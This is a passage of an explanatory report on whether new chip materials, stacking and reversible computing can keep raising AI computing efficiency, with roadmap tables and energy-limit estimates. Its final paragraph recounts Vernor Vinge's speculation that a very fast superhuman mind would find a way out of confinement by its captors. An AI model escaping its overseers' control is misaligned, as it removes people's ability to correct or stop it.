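| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | Silicon | 336 billion | Over 1 GHz |

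Rubin has 57 million times as many transistors as Fudan's chip, a gap of about 26 doublings. Between 2017 and 2025, the record transistor count for atom-thin processors doubled every 17 months, and at that rate it would reach Rubin's total in the early 2060s. The count could rise much faster once the materials are good enough, because existing factories can already print billions of transistors at a time. Defects are the main constraint, since even at Fudan's yield of 99.92%, a chip with as many transistors as Rubin would have about 270 million defective ones.

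The transistor density of atom-thin chips is also still far below that of silicon chips. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) gives the size of Fudan's chip as 6 millimetres by 6 millimetres, which works out at 164 transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has about 120 million per square millimetre.

Even if engineers close these gaps, Trakarnvanich and colleagues doubt that atom-thin transistors will overtake silicon in the fastest processors in the foreseeable future, because their electrons' top speed is no higher than in silicon. Nobody has yet reached what they propose calling "2D supremacy", which requires atom-thin transistors with gates under 10 nanometres to match or beat silicon on three of five measures, including current, leakage control and consistency.

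In the simulations reviewed, flat circuits made from atom-thin semiconductors leak less than advanced silicon but switch more slowly and usually use more energy per switch. Stacking looks more promising. Pairs of tungsten disulfide transistors, one above the other, improved delay by more than 50% and fit ten times as many devices as silicon sheets. But if each transistor used the same energy and switched as often, ten times as many would draw ten times the power. An AI data centre short of electricity would therefore gain little from the extra density alone.

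Lower voltage would help such a data centre more, and atom-thin materials could also be used to make tunnelling transistors, which are not bound by the 60-millivolt rule. Media OutReach Newswire's *PolyU develops quantum-tunnelling field-effect transistor...* (2026) describes one from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, made of alternating layers of bismuth and indium selenide. It switches over 160 millivolts, compared with 800 for a conventional design. If whole circuits could run on a fifth of the voltage, switching energy in both the wires and the transistors would fall 25-fold at the same capacitance. So far the team has made individual devices, but a processor would need billions, in both n-type and p-type versions.

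## The chip industry's roadmap to the 2040s

imec's roadmap schedules atom-thin semiconductors to carry current in mainstream logic in the 2040s. It gives no such date for the other two families of post-silicon material. imec develops new manufacturing steps with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML, often a decade before production. Its roadmap, which it revises about once a year, is therefore a good guide to what the largest chipmakers are preparing.

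In the 2026 version of the roadmap, chips use stacks of thin silicon sheets until about 2031. This design recently entered mass production. From about 2033, chipmakers stack the n-type and p-type transistors of each CMOS pair instead of placing them side by side. The resulting device, called a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), still has silicon channels. Atom-thin channels arrive only at the A2 node, after 2038.

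*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to the version of the roadmap that chief executive Patrick Vandenameele presented in May, puts A2 at around 2041. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports a version with later dates of 2034 for stacked transistors, 2043 for A2 and 2046 for a further atom-thin generation. Mujtaba says these years mark the end of development, so production would start later. On that schedule, atom-thin logic would barely exist by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

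### One doubling every seven years

Node names are no help in judging progress, because nothing on an A7 chip measures 7 angstroms (0.7 nanometres). Two real dimensions are more useful. Designers build logic from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. All the cells in a library have the same height, and the width of each depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. Multiplying pitch by height gives the basic unit of area. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists both dimensions, from which the last two columns follow:

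| Node | Year | Gate pitch × cell height | Area | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 × 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 3.2 |

Density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every seven years. Doubling every two years would raise it 64-fold over the same period. Mujtaba dates N2 to 2025 and A3 to 2040, which would make each doubling take almost nine years.

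Real chips may also fall short of imec's figures. In its densest version, Intel's 18A, which belongs to the N2 generation, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 160 nanometres, so its basic unit is 26% larger than imec's.

The transistors aren't due to get much faster either. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, researchers simulated a ring of 15 inverters at the cell sizes of A7, A5 and A3. They aimed to keep the ring as fast at each node while limiting the rise in power per square millimetre. This is difficult because smaller cells have more stray capacitance and narrower channels, which carry less current. At A7, reducing the capacitance is enough to match N2. A5 also needs an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors and a gate that wraps the channel more effectively. To keep the circuit about as fast in 2038 as it is now, A3 needs all of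 this plus silicon crystals cut in a different direction for each type of transistor, which raises the current by up to 20%.

The researchers next plan to try germanium in the p-type channels and keep silicon in the n-type channels. Germanium, which silicon replaced in the era of discrete transistors, could therefore be the first material to take over part of silicon's role in these chips.

AI chips could improve by more than these figures, because much of their time and energy goes into moving data. The roadmap also covers the interposer, a slab of silicon that connects a processor to its memory. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports that the interposer will hold memory of its own, whose bandwidth per square millimetre will grow 200-fold between A14 and A2. That improvement comes mostly from putting memory closer to the processor, and starts long before the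 channel material changes.

### Why the gate pitch stops at 42 nanometres

The gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5 because each pitch has to hold a gate, a metal contact and two strips of insulation between them. In illustrative round numbers, a 14-nanometre gate, a 16-nanometre contact and two 6-nanometre strips add up to 42. Lithography isn't the obstacle, since the wires on an N2 chip already repeat every 22 nanometres.

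A transistor's gate, contacts and insulation are all hard to shrink. A shorter gate loses control of the channel and leaks current, unless the silicon is made so thin that its electron mobility collapses. A shorter contact has more resistance because the current has less area to pass through. Thinner insulation increases the capacitance between gate and contact, so switching the transistor takes more energy.

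Chipmakers can still reduce the cell's height, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the planned density gain on a logarithmic scale. In an ordinary cell, the n-type and p-type transistors sit side by side with a gap between them. Stacking them, as CFETs do, removes the gap. Moving the power wires from above the transistors to the underside of the chip also frees space for signal wires. imec regards this backside power delivery as a requirement for CFETs.

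Stacking greatly increases density, but the gain is spread over many years. Mujtaba puts the density at 1.6 to 1.8 times that of ordinary stacked sheets. In imec's table, however, density rises only 1.2-fold from A10 to A7, and reaches 1.5 times the A10 level at A5 and 2.1 times at A3.

Stacked transistors (CFETs) are also difficult to make. According to a post on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, the high-temperature steps that form a transistor now happen once, but a CFET needs them twice. The lower transistor must survive the heat used to build the upper one, which requires heat-resistant materials and can't be achieved through better lithography.

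### Heat in a stack

A chip's temperature rise above its coolant is roughly its power per unit area multiplied by its thermal resistance, which measures how hard it is for heat to escape. Stacking transistors increases both. Suppose a flat chip runs 40°C above its coolant. Doubling the number of transistors in the same area, with each using as much power as before, raises that to 80°C. If thermal resistance also increases by a fifth, the rise is 96°C. Designers would have to slow the chip down or leave parts of it idle well before that point.

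Thermal resistance rises because a stack has insulating layers between its transistors, and silicon dioxide conducts heat about a hundred times worse than silicon. Backside power delivery adds to the problem by placing wiring on the side where heat normally leaves through solid silicon. In presenting its 2022 roadmap, imec argued that the copper in that wiring conducts heat well enough to limit this effect. It now also suggests placing a material with high thermal conductivity under the transistors to ease concerns about the reliability of hot CFETs.

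If an A3 chip has 3.2 times as many transistors per square millimetre as an N2 chip, as in the density table, and its transistors switch as often, each must use 69% less power to keep the heat per square millimetre the same. Otherwise a data centre can't use all the extra transistors at once, even if they are cheap to make.

### What atom-thin channels would add

A new channel material would by itself increase density only slightly, although Mujtaba associates the move to atom-thin channels with "ultra-high density". In the example above, shortening the gate from 14 to 8 nanometres reduces the pitch from 42 to 36 nanometres, which makes the chip 17% denser, a smaller gain than any single step in imec's table. Most of the density comes from stacking, which works with silicon.

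The better argument for the change is lower power use. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* puts the channels at A2 below 10 nanometres, too short for silicon to combine low leakage with a strong current. An atom-thin channel should still switch off easily at that length. In 2024 imec reported stacked-sheet transistors with molybdenum disulfide channels and a record on/off ratio of more than a billion. The ratio for silicon CMOS commonly exceeds 10 million. A shorter gate also holds less charge, so switching it can use less energy.

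Atom-thin transistors have not yet been shown to save energy. If an atom-thin transistor needed 62 millivolts for each tenfold change in current and a silicon one needed 70, the atom-thin transistor would need 40 millivolts less for a 100,000-fold change. Lowering a 0.7-volt supply by that much would cut switching energy by about 11%. The shorter gate would save more, but the wires would need as much charge as before. In the simulations that Trakarnvanich and colleagues reviewed, flat atom-thin circuits usually used more energy per switch than advanced silicon.

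### IBM's "sub-1 nanometre" silicon

While researchers work on these materials, silicon keeps improving. In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced what it called the first sub-1-nanometre chip technology, with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. That is almost twice the density of the 2-nanometre chip IBM unveiled in 2021, so density in IBM's demonstrations has taken about five years to double.

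The nanostack design bonds two wafers so that one layer of transistors lies above the other, staggered like bricks. Because the layers start out on separate wafers, engineers can choose a different channel material for each. IBM expects the approach to extend scaling to 2040 (*What is a nanostack?*).

IBM's two accounts of the energy saving don't match. The announcement projects 70% greater efficiency than the 2-nanometre chip, which would cut the energy per operation by 41%. The explainer projects 70% less energy, which would make the chip 3.3 times as efficient. If twice as many transistors switched as often as before, the chip would produce 18% more heat per square millimetre with a 41% saving, but 40% less with a 70% saving.

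IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* also estimates that an AI chip made this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations a second, six times as many as today's popular chips, and cut a three-month training run to a couple of weeks. The implied baseline of 1,500 trillion is low, since Nvidia's B200, from 2024, performs about 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

These are projections. The experiments IBM lists tested the bonding, the separate channels and a working inverter, which is far simpler than a processor. IBM hopes for production in as little as five years, but still needs bonding layers that conduct heat, better inspection methods and software for designing in three dimensions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *IBM and Siemens collaborate to advance nanostack chip architecture* that the two companies are now working on design, simulation and production problems.

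IBM's previous record shows how long it can take to get from a demonstration to manufacturing. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, aims to manufacture chips with IBM's 2-nanometre technology in 2027, six years after IBM demonstrated it. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has working transistors but is having trouble combining them into memory cells, which puts the 2027 target at risk.

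Other ways of stacking silicon have reached customers sooner. Huawei folds blocks of logic on top of each other but leaves the transistors within them side by side. According to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), this raised the transistor density of the company's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip by 53.5%, to 238 million per square millimetre.

### How far to trust the dates

imec's earlier roadmaps make it possible to check its forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* describes the 2022 version, and PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive* gives the 2025 date for A2:

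| Version | Stacked transistors | A2 node |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2032 | 2036 |
| 2025 | 2031 | 2039 |
| May–June 2026 | 2033 | 2041 |
| June 2026, as Mujtaba reports it | 2034 | 2043 |
| November 2026 | 2036 | Not given |

The last row comes from Vandenameele, who now expects commercial CFETs only at the A5 node, three years later than imec said in the middle of the year. Another early version of the roadmap, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, put their arrival in 2028.

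In 2022, imec's roadmap put stacked transistors ten years away and the A2 node fourteen; in November 2026, they were still ten and about fifteen years away. Some of this delay may be relabelling, since imec can move a technology from one node to another, but factories still can't use the technology any sooner.

Forecasts made only a few years ahead have been more accurate. The 2022 roadmap forecast 2-nanometre chips with stacked sheets for 2024, and they reached mass production about a year late. In 2023 imec expected High-NA lithography, which prints finer patterns, to enter volume production in 2025 or 2026. Intel accepted its first commercial High-NA machine in December 2025, but imec now expects chipmakers to adopt the technology at the A14 node in 2028. TSMC doesn't plan to use it even then.

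imec has been better at predicting the order of events than their timing. Stacked sheets did follow the earlier fin-shaped transistors, and every version puts stacked silicon transistors before atom-thin ones. It would therefore be surprising if atom-thin channels reached leading processors before 2041, and a delay of several years would be normal.

Forecasters have also been wrong about when silicon transistors would stop shrinking. When graphene first attracted attention, the industry's roadmap projected an end to CMOS scaling around 2022, but imec now plans to keep making silicon cells smaller until at least 2038. Silicon's successors have been late, so any new material will have to compete with much better silicon than is available today.

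## The energy limits that any chip material must face

Energy mostly determines how much better silicon can get. Chipmakers can stack more transistors in the same area, but a chip can use them all only if it can shed their heat, and a data centre can run only as many chips as its electricity supply allows. In 2023 Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum number of operations per joule that CMOS could ever achieve, and very little of their calculation depends on the channel material.

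### The energy of one operation

They considered arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, about the shortest that developers can use to train neural networks. Each operation uses energy in two main ways, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

E = QN + CLNV²

Q is the energy a transistor loses each time it switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the wire capacitance per unit length, L is the average length of wire charged at each switch, and V is the supply voltage.

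Q can't be too small, because heat can push electrons over the barrier that holds a bit in place. The chance of this falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is now the height of the barrier and kT, the thermal energy, is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. In a chip with a hundred billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, heat has 10^20 chances a second to cause an error. By this simple estimate, limiting errors to one a year requires a barrier of about 63 kT, or 2.6 × 10^-19 joules. Ho and colleagues use values of Q from roughly a tenth of that figure to roughly four times it.

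The estimate of N starts from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using 16 AND gates and 12 adders. It needs 368 transistors, rounded down here to 300 because designers can usually save a few by optimising the whole circuit. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each clock tick, so the minimum is 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuits. Nvidia's H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip works on those operations, the overhead is tenfold, so the upper figure for N is 3,000.

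The wire term comes from basic circuit theory. Charging a wire to voltage V draws a charge of CLV from the supply, which uses CLV² of energy. Half of that energy turns to heat in the wire's resistance during charging. The other half is stored on the wire and turns to heat when the wire discharges.

| Quantity | Range | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 1.7 × 10^-19 joules |
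| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | 0.63 |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

The midpoints are geometric because the ranges span orders of magnitude. With these midpoints, the formula gives 5.2 × 10^-17 joules for the transistors and 5.5 × 10^-17 for the wires, or about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a typical figure of 4.7 × 10^15. This is lower because in most combinations either the wires or the transistors use a lot of energy, and either one is enough to make the total high.

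The estimate leaves out leakage. The fin-shaped transistors of the 2010s leak so little that 80 billion of them would waste about a hundredth of a watt, and future ones might waste a thousandth of that. Leakage stays this low only if the supply voltage is high enough, which is a problem at the bottom of the estimate's voltage range. At 0.1 volts, a conventional transistor's on/off ratio can't exceed about 46. If the transistor leaks as little as projected, its on-current is so weak that charging even a 49-nanometre wire takes microseconds, thousands of times longer than a clock cycle today. Holding the voltage at 0.5 volts and keeping the other inputs at their middle values lowers the estimate from 9 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15.

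### How much room is left

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues calculated their ceiling for 4-bit operations. Multiplying two numbers digit by digit takes work proportional to the square of their length, so they divided the ceiling by 16 to compare it with the H100. The result is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Their results vary by about a factor of five in either direction, and they summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

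At Epoch AI's rate of roughly 40% a year, efficiency has since risen about 2.7-fold in three years, leaving around a 75-fold gain before the ceiling. Chips would reach that ceiling in about 2039 at the same rate, or between 2035 and 2044 for the ends of the range. imec's roadmap puts atom-thin channels in mainstream logic at around 2041, so they may arrive when conventional chips of any material have little efficiency left to gain.

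The factor of 75 is rough, though, because it depends on the chip and even more on the number format. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, manages about 2.2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule if its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, which is only 1.6 times the H100's figure. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, which fits the B200's 4-bit arithmetic. When both are measured at 4 bits, the ceiling is 470 times higher than the chips' efficiency. The gap is wider at 4 bits because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a real chip's speed instead of quadrupling it. Better circuits for short numbers could recover some of that difference without any improvement in transistors.

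Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, are much more pessimistic. They think conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its limit. The industry roadmap they used has the energy of a logic signal levelling off at about 0.2 femtojoules around 2030, roughly half the level when they wrote, and they think it could perhaps fall by another factor of four before thermal noise becomes a problem. Transistor density keeps rising on that roadmap, and using all the extra transistors at full speed by 2037 would take eight times the power per unit area, so a 700-watt chip would have to shed 5,600 watts.

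Much of the disagreement is about overhead. A logic gate has to drive wires and several other gates, which Frank and Edwards say takes 30 to 40 times as much energy as switching all the channels of its own transistors. Their estimate keeps that overhead, while Ho and colleagues allow for much shorter wires and lower voltages. The two estimates also measure different things, since an AI chip can improve by using fewer gates for each operation. Frank and Edwards compared ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the fastest of 2022. Efficiency rose about 41,600-fold, with devices contributing a factor of 200 and system design a factor of 208. If design again improved as much as devices, a tenfold gain in device efficiency would become a hundredfold gain in computing efficiency. But AI chips already devote much more of their circuitry to arithmetic than general-purpose processors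 do, so the tenfold gain from design may be harder to achieve.

Even the 2023 estimate allows for enormous training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's energy use, about 5 × 10^20 joules, would power 10^35 16-bit operations at the efficiency ceiling, some ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. No one will devote that much energy to training, but a gigawatt data centre running for nine months at the same efficiency would perform about 7 × 10^30 operations, still several hundred thousand times GPT-4's total.

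### Why the channel matters less than it seems

Wires already take a large share of a chip's energy. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement of about half the energy of switching, and think the share has probably grown since. They give about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip and 5 for reading one bit from external memory. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations on it.

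A wire's capacitance depends on its shape, its distance from other wires and the insulator between them, so changing the channel material in the transistors below doesn't affect it. Ho and colleagues reviewed industry roadmaps published between 2007 and 2022 and found that wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. A better insulator could reduce it by at most a factor of four, and the best insulators tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart also reduces capacitance, but it makes them longer.

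Suppose wires take half of a chip's energy, and a new channel material lets transistors switch without using any. The chip becomes twice as efficient, which is about two years of progress at the recent rate. Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 volts achieves nearly the same gain with ordinary transistors, because the energy used by both wires and transistors scales with the square of the voltage, which falls by about half. Most of a new material's benefit therefore has to come from letting the whole chip run at a lower voltage. The material could also shorten the wires by making the chip denser, but most of the density gain on imec's roadmap comes from stacking.

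### The 60-millivolt limit

Thermal energy limits how far a transistor's operating voltage can be lowered. At room temperature, a conventional transistor of any material needs at least 60 millivolts on the gate for each tenfold change in current. An on/off ratio of 10,000 therefore takes at least 0.24 volts, and a ratio of 10 million takes at least 0.42 volts.

In theory, logic can work at 36 millivolts. At that voltage, the on-current would be only four times the leakage, and Ho and colleagues expect the overhead of correcting errors to cancel out the energy saved. In simulations of real circuits, energy per operation was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that the extra energy leaked during each operation exceeds the energy saved on switching. Ho and colleagues cite another estimate that fast chips need about 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage down and 0.3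 drives enough current.

A better channel can't do much about the first 0.2 volts, but it can reduce the other 0.3, because a material that conducts better needs less voltage to carry the same current. If a very good channel needed only 0.1 volts instead of 0.3, the supply could drop from 0.5 to 0.3 volts, which would cut the energy by 64% and make the chip 2.8 times as efficient. The 0.1-volt figure is a generous assumption, and the gain would equal about three years of recent progress.

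Tunnelling transistors could save more energy because their switching mechanism is not bound by the 60-millivolt limit. High mobility would not provide the same saving.

### Better wires

Since wires use so much of the energy, a new wire material might seem more valuable than a new channel. Copper has carried signals on advanced chips for decades, but it conducts less well as it gets thinner. Electrons in copper travel about 39 nanometres between collisions, according to *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects* (2025). In a wire thinner than that, they keep hitting the surfaces and the boundaries between crystal grains, so the resistivity rises steeply.

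In November 2026, a team led by Stanford University reported in *Nature* that niobium phosphide conducts better as it gets thinner. The material is a topological semimetal, whose surfaces conduct better than its interior. According to the US National Science Foundation, thinning it removes the interior but leaves the surfaces intact, so the surfaces carry a larger share of the current. An electron's direction of travel at the surface is tied to its spin, so it can't easily bounce backwards.

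The team made flat ribbons 5 to 6 nanometres wide and about 1.5 nanometres thick, and found that resistivity fell as the ribbons narrowed. Gibson (2026), in *Nanoscale wires could make computer chips more efficient*, quotes Haotian Su, the study's first author, as saying that conduction along the surfaces and edges is "surprisingly insensitive" to roughness and oxidation. That would be a considerable advantage in a factory. The ribbons also work at room temperature, and manufacturers can make them with standard industrial methods.

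Футуро's *Нові 6-нанометрові дроти з фосфіду ніобію відкривають шлях*, a Ukrainian news report, gives a measured resistivity of 18 ± 4.1 microohm-centimetres for a niobium phosphide ribbon with a cross-section of about 9 square nanometres. The researchers say this is lower than the resistivity of conventional metals of similar size, but it is still about ten times that of copper in a thick wire. A ribbon that small has a resistance of about 20,000 ohms per micrometre. Delay rises with the square of a wire's length, because resistance and capacitance both grow with length. At 2 picofarads per centimetre, a signal would take around 4 picoseconds to charge 1 micrometre of this ribbon and around 400 to charge 10 micrometres, which is longer than a clock cycle at 3 gigahertz. Niobium phosphide therefore suits only the shortest and thinnest connections, and thicker copper would still carry everything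 else.

Lower resistance saves energy only indirectly. Resistance doesn't appear in CLV², so a wire with half the resistance charges faster but turns the same amount of energy into heat. Designers can use the extra speed to save energy by leaving out some of the amplifiers that push signals along slow wires, or by lowering the voltage and running at the old speed. Niobium phosphide is also unproven in a chip. Футуро reports that the team, which included researchers from TSMC, has yet to establish how durable it is and how well it fits into existing manufacturing.

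Optical links could carry data over long distances with less energy than wires, because light doesn't have to charge the path it travels along. Memristors do arithmetic inside the memory, so data doesn't have to travel as far. Ho and colleagues excluded both technologies from their definition of CMOS, so their ceiling doesn't apply to a chip that relies heavily on either.

### The Landauer limit

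A much higher ceiling applies to all computers that discard information, whatever they are made of. Erasing a memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 means forcing it to 0, so two possible states become one and the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy by absorbing heat. The minimum heat is kT ln 2 per bit, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

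Forethought converts this limit into operations per joule. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so at least 8 bits are lost. Allowing two more for intermediate steps brings the total to ten, which gives a ceiling of roughly 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the efficiency of chips in early 2025.

It is also more than 6,000 times the CMOS ceiling, and the middle values in the table explain the difference. Reliable switching takes about 60 times the Landauer limit. An operation takes 300 switches instead of ten erasures, which adds another factor of 30. The wires double the total, and the uncertainty in the inputs roughly doubles it again. A new channel material would mainly reduce the wires' share, by lowering the voltage, and would still leave a factor of several thousand.

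Cooling a computer does not lower the minimum total energy it needs per bit. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, falls with temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, and real ones use more. Cooling can still help actual chips. The 60-millivolt limit also falls with temperature, to about 15 millivolts at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and chips operate so far above the Landauer limit that lower voltages might save more energy than the refrigerator uses.

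### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, which a computer doesn't have to do. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible inputs give the same output, 0. A gate that also outputs its inputs loses nothing, so its operation can be reversed. But the machine soon fills up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can clear them by finishing the calculation, copying the answer to blank memory, and then running every step in reverse until it is back where it started. In principle, this kind of reversible computing has no minimum energy per operation.

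Reversible logic saves nothing if the circuit still dumps its charge at every step, so engineers combine it with adiabatic switching, which charges wires gradually. Suppose a circuit has total capacitance C, and a steady current charges it through resistance R over a time t. The heat lost is

(RC/t) × CV²

A conventional circuit loses half of CV² each time it charges, however low its resistance. If an adiabatic circuit takes 100 times RC to charge, it loses 1% of CV², a fiftieth as much. The rest of the energy returns to the supply when the circuit discharges. The supply has to be a kind of resonator, in which energy swings back and forth. Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories simulated a resonator that lost about 0.2% of its energy per cycle, though with a simple stand-in for the circuit.

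Switching more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak the whole time. If each switch takes time t, the switching loss is proportional to 1/t and the leakage loss to t, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Frank and Edwards modelled chips based on the industry roadmap and found that adiabatic switching could make them up to about 400 times as efficient as conventional CMOS. They describe these results as preliminary, and the largest gains occur at very low power, where each chip runs slowly.

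A new channel material could matter more in adiabatic logic than in ordinary logic. At the speed that minimizes energy use, the energy per switch is proportional to the square root of the product of resistance and leakage. A transistor with the same resistance and a hundredth of the leakage would use a tenth of the energy, but it would have to run at a tenth of the speed. Atom-thin semiconductors can have extremely low leakage. This is only a modest advantage in a chip that spends most of its energy charging wires, but in an adiabatic chip, leakage would set the limit.

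The economics of adiabatic chips are discouraging for now. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If an adiabatic chip used a tenth of the energy per operation but ran at a tenth of the speed, a buyer would need ten of them to do the same work and would save $2,700 in electricity. That would make sense only if chips became very cheap or electricity very scarce. The hardware is also at an early stage. Sandia sent a test chip of one fully adiabatic design for manufacture in August 2020, and most of Frank and Edwards' other evidence comes from simulation.

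Quantum mechanics also limits how fast reversible computers can run, but that limit is too distant to stop chips from improving. A system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a distinctly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In 2000 the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd used this rule to calculate that 1 kilogram of matter, with E equal to mc², could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. To reach that rate, the computer would have to turn its whole mass into energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees.

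### How much is enough?

The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about five times the figure for chips in early 2025 and about a hundredth of the CMOS ceiling.

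Frank and Edwards get a similar answer by counting the brain's signals. A hundred billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, firing 0.7 times a second, produce 7 × 10^14 signals a second, or 3.5 × 10^13 per joule. They assume that one signal across a connection is worth one arithmetic operation, though nobody knows whether it is, and find that the H100 is about an eighth as efficient as the brain. They call the whole comparison "very rough". The agreement with Carlsmith is weaker evidence than it looks, because his estimate also relies partly on counting signals at connections.

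The uncertainty is huge. Carlsmith's main range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and he gave a chance of less than 10% that the answer exceeds 10^21:

| FLOP per second to match the brain | Per joule at 20 watts | Compared with the CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | About 9,000 times lower |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | About 90 times lower |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2001) | 10^15 | About 5 times lower |
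| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | About equal |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | About 10,000 times higher |

If the first row is right, chips became more efficient than the brain years ago. If the fourth is right, they would only just match the brain before they could improve no further. The last row is close to the physical limit. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second, which allows 7 × 10^20 operations a second at ten erasures per operation. The limit would not apply if the brain computed reversibly, but there is no sign that it does.

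Chips can be less efficient than brains, however, because a data centre can use far more than a brain's 20 watts. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a gigawatt of chips from early 2025 could match the raw computing of about ten million brains, if all the power went to the chips and they ran at full speed. At the CMOS ceiling, the same gigawatt would match nearly five billion. If matching a brain actually takes 10^17 FLOP/s, those numbers fall to 100,000 and 47 million.

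Conventional chips probably have enough room left to run human-level intelligence on a large scale, provided somebody has the software. It is harder to say how much more a superintelligence would need, because nobody has a working one whose power use they could measure. Forethought sees far more room for growth in software and in the number of chips than in conventional chip technology, for which it adopts the same 200-fold estimate. Kurzweil's forecast depends on much larger gains in the hardware itself. He expected computing per dollar to rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and 2045, but at the CMOS ceiling the cost of electricity alone would make that impossible. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $1,000 buys 3.6 × 10^10 joules. Spread over a year, that is enough for about 5 × 10^18 4-bit operations a second, while he expected $1,000 worth of computing to deliver 10^26.

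## Speed against intelligence, tested on chess engines and reasoning models

An AI that runs on faster chips gives its answers sooner. Sceptics have argued since the 1990s that this doesn't make the answers better. Chess is a good test of this claim, because researchers can run the same program at different speeds and measure how much better it plays. Language models that reason before answering are a second test, on a much wider range of problems.

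### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. Strong superhumanity is something more, which Vinge found hard to define precisely. To argue that speed alone wouldn't be enough, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

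Vinge took speed seriously. He thought that a mind running a million times faster than its captors, with about 19,000 years to think for each week of theirs, would find a way out of confinement. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, a forecast he based largely on hardware trends.

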